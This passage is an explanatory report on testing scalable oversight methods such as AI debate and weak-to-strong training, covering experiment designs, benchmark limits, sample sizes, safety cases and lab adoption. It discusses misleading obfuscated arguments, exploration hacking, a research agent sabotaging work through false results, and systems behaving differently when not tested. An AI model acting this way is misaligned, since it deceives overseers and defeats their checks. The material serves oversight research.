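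A longer test would fix the stopping point in advance, at perhaps ten times the number of steps needed to reach the peak, and report the proposer's accuracy there. It could use similar mathematics problems and several frozen judges of decreasing strength. The baseline without a critic would need the same learning rate and number of proposer updates as debate, since debate had gentler settings in the original comparison. Each method would need several runs.

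Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the judge's verdicts deteriorate may matter more than how good they are at the start. The main measure would therefore be the drop in the judge's MCC over a fixed number of updates. Debate would have failed as a scalable method if this drop got steeper with each weaker judge and extra rebuttals did not slow it. It would also be a bad result if the judge's MCC held steady for longer than the baseline's and then fell, because a developer without an answer key could not anticipate the fall.

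### Flaws that only the experimenters can find

Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, are hard to study because the researchers usually can't find the flaw either. Experimenters could avoid this problem by using the prime-number example in Brown-Cohen and colleagues and multiplying the two primes themselves. They would then know which of the proposer's ten ranges contains a factor, while the debaters would know only that one of them does.

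A series of such problems would use longer and longer numbers, starting with some that the critic can factor. The judge only has to check a division at the end. Researchers would record how often the critic challenges the false range and how often the false argument wins. In ordinary recursive debate, the critic's rate of challenging the false range should drop to the 10% expected from guessing as the numbers get longer, which would confirm a known weakness. The same problems would also test prover-estimator debate, whose rules should give false arguments less reward than true ones. If trained models received about as much reward for false arguments, the guarantee would have failed to hold in training.

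These problems are artificial, and real debaters may never use such arguments. Buhl and colleagues list it as an open question whether these arguments emerge at all. A follow-up could train debaters on long programs without planting anything, then have experts search the winning arguments for flaws the critic missed.

### Forecasts, proofs and chess

Some tasks, such as forecasting, have answers that become available without an expert more capable than the system. Debaters could argue about whether an event will happen within three months, and a person or a weaker model could give a probability before and after reading the debate. No model can have seen the answer in its training data. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If judges became more confident after debates but their scores didn't improve, debate would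 have persuaded them without informing them. Researchers would also have to score the debaters' own forecasts, because the experiment needs debaters who know more about the future than the judge does.

A proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Debaters would argue in ordinary language about whether a proof is sound, and the judge would decide without seeing the formal check. Comparing the judge's verdict with that check would test whether the judge can assess the reasoning, which comparing final answers can't do. Debate would fail the test if judges accepted as many unsound proofs with a critic as without one. The software certifies only the formal statement, so someone would still have to confirm that it means the same as the original problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest giving debaters formal verification as a tool. That could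 be useful in practice, but it wouldn't test whether debate helps the judge, because the software would settle the dispute.

Chess allows the widest gap of the three. Engines play far better than any person, and researchers can set an engine's strength by limiting how long it searches. Two language models, each with an engine of the same strength, could recommend different moves to a club player and support them with lines of play. A stronger engine would then score the move the player chose. If the player stays the same, better engines should lead to better choices. If the choices stopped improving or got worse as the engines got stronger, the cause could be the player's judgment, or it could be that the language models explain engine moves badly. Researchers would therefore need to test the models' explanations on simple positions first.

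Proofs and chess also suit weak-to-strong training. A fixed weak model would label proofs or moves for a series of increasingly large students. In OpenAI's earlier chess experiments, larger students recovered a smaller share of their own ceilings. The same result would count against the method if intermediate models also did not help.

### From tasks with answers to tasks without them

All these designs require the correct answer to become known eventually, but oversight matters most for questions where it never will. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but say they have not shown this. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones where no objective answer exists.

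Researchers could plant errors in experiment plans to test whether debate skills learned on code and mathematics transfer to judging those plans. Experts would take a few hundred sound plans and add one serious confounding factor to half of them. Models trained by debate only on code and mathematics would then debate every plan once, before a judge who doesn't know which plans were altered. Researchers would measure the share of altered plans the judge rejects and the share of sound plans she rejects by mistake. If the trained debaters did no better than the same models before training, the skill would not have transferred. Even if they did better, the experiment wouldn't show whether debate exposes kinds of error that experts don't know about, since experts can't plant those.

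Weak-to-strong training needs a similar test in which the correct answers are kept hidden. Anthropic argues that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let automated research move on to problems that nobody can grade by outcome, and that designing evaluations is the main bottleneck. Its AI agents were allowed unlimited submissions to a scoring server, but in a transfer test the researchers would have to fix the method beforehand and submit once.

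### A shrinking supply of tasks

A good test needs problems that the stronger system still gets wrong and an answer key that is more reliable than the system. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either saturated or noisily labelled.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong. If a system is right on 70% of the problems, roughly one in nine of its apparent mistakes is an error in the key. If it is right on 95%, about half of them are. An honest critic who defends a correct answer that the key marks wrong then loses, and the experiment counts the judge as fooled. Debates can help repair a key, since Elasky and colleagues found many faulty tests by reading their debates, but each repair takes time.

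The hardest benchmarks don't stay difficult for long. In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggested using FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, for the next experiments. QbitAI reported in September 2026, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. That tier has 43 problems, so a critic of GPT-6 Astra would have about one wrong answer to catch.

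Researchers can still use older debaters on these problems, but that tests gaps between older models. Problems built from a secret answer, such as factoring the product of large primes, should stay useful for longer, because researchers can make them as hard as they like and always know the answer.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose judges are right 70% of the time without debate and 75% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, using different questions for each group, the number of questions per group is

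$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25\,]}{(0.75-0.70)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}250$$

The ARC-AGI-2 set that Elasky and colleagues used has 120 puzzles. With that many in each group, accuracy would have to rise from 70% to about 85% for an experiment to have the same chance of detecting the improvement.

Using the same questions in both groups reduces the number needed. If the two protocols lead to different results on 15% of the questions, about 470 questions are enough to detect the five-point difference. Elasky and colleagues paired their questions this way, but the uncertainty on the puzzles is still large. The 95% interval for debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy is 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pair and 6 to 26 for the Opus pair.

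Testing a claim about scaling takes even more data, because it means comparing one gain with another. A study with separate questions in each of four groups would need about 2,500 questions per group, or 10,000 verdicts in total, to detect that debate's advantage had shrunk from ten points to five as the gap widened. That is about 20 times as many verdicts as Carro and colleagues collected from people.

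### What experiments could add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It rests on four claims, and experiments could support each of them only in part:

| Claim | What experiments could show | What they would leave open |
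|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Further training brings little improvement | Whether the agent is avoiding strategies it does not want training to reinforce |
| Good play means mostly correct answers | How often judges make systematic errors on questions with known answers | Whether the protocol matches a full examination of every argument, and how judges err where no answer is known |
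| The error rate stays low during deployment | The error rate on new checkable tasks while training continues | The error rate on tasks nobody can check |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | How many bad actions a test team needs to sabotage a project | Whether the team has thought of every route |

The problem in the first row is called exploration hacking. A model that never tries a rewarding strategy can't learn it, and the training curve will look as if learning had finished. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence it was not holding back. They don't know how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap.

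For the second claim, they compare debate with a hypothetical process that examines every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each one. This process would be impractical to run, so they ask for a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. They also need the arguments to be stable, but they leave a placeholder where the evidence for this would go. Experiments could find important arguments that are unstable, but finding stable ones, however many, would not prove that the rest are stable.

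The fourth claim depends on whether enough bad actions get through for an agent to commit sabotage. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, about ten bad actions get through, so the setting is safe only if sabotage takes more than that. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which these errors are coordinated attempts to do harm.

Measuring such a low error rate directly would be hard. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, so getting that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 flawless trials. If checking one of the sketch's 5-to-15-day assignments takes as long as doing it, 3,000 checks would take roughly 60 to 180 person-years. The evidence would also apply only if the system behaved the same way when not being tested. Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong case is possible with current techniques.

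### Whether any laboratory uses these methods

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. They made the remark in passing, in a paper about whether researchers understand the work their AI systems produce, and do not describe a search for counterexamples.

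The nearest published cases are consistent with it. Kenton and colleagues trained a Google DeepMind model by debate, but only as a research experiment on mathematics. The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the weak-to-strong gains Anthropic's agents found did not carry over to the company's production training system.

A later experiment used a setting closer to a real product. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours designing training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This closed 65% of the stronger model's safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which was trained with Anthropic's own procedure. The experiment had a weaker model supervise a stronger one, but it did not involve debate.

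*Debate with self play best of n optimization*, the post about the Arcadia experiments, calls laboratories "increasingly likely" to train against protocols like debate, which is a prediction. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so one of them could already be using debate without saying so. The remark by Bodkin and colleagues is therefore a reasonable description of the public record but much weaker evidence of what laboratories do.

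Bodkin and colleagues also suggest that the need may arise sooner than the theory of superhuman systems implies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the volume may overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for them to understand. A laboratory could test debate on that problem now by giving reviewers a fixed number of hours and counting how many known bugs they catch with and without a critic.
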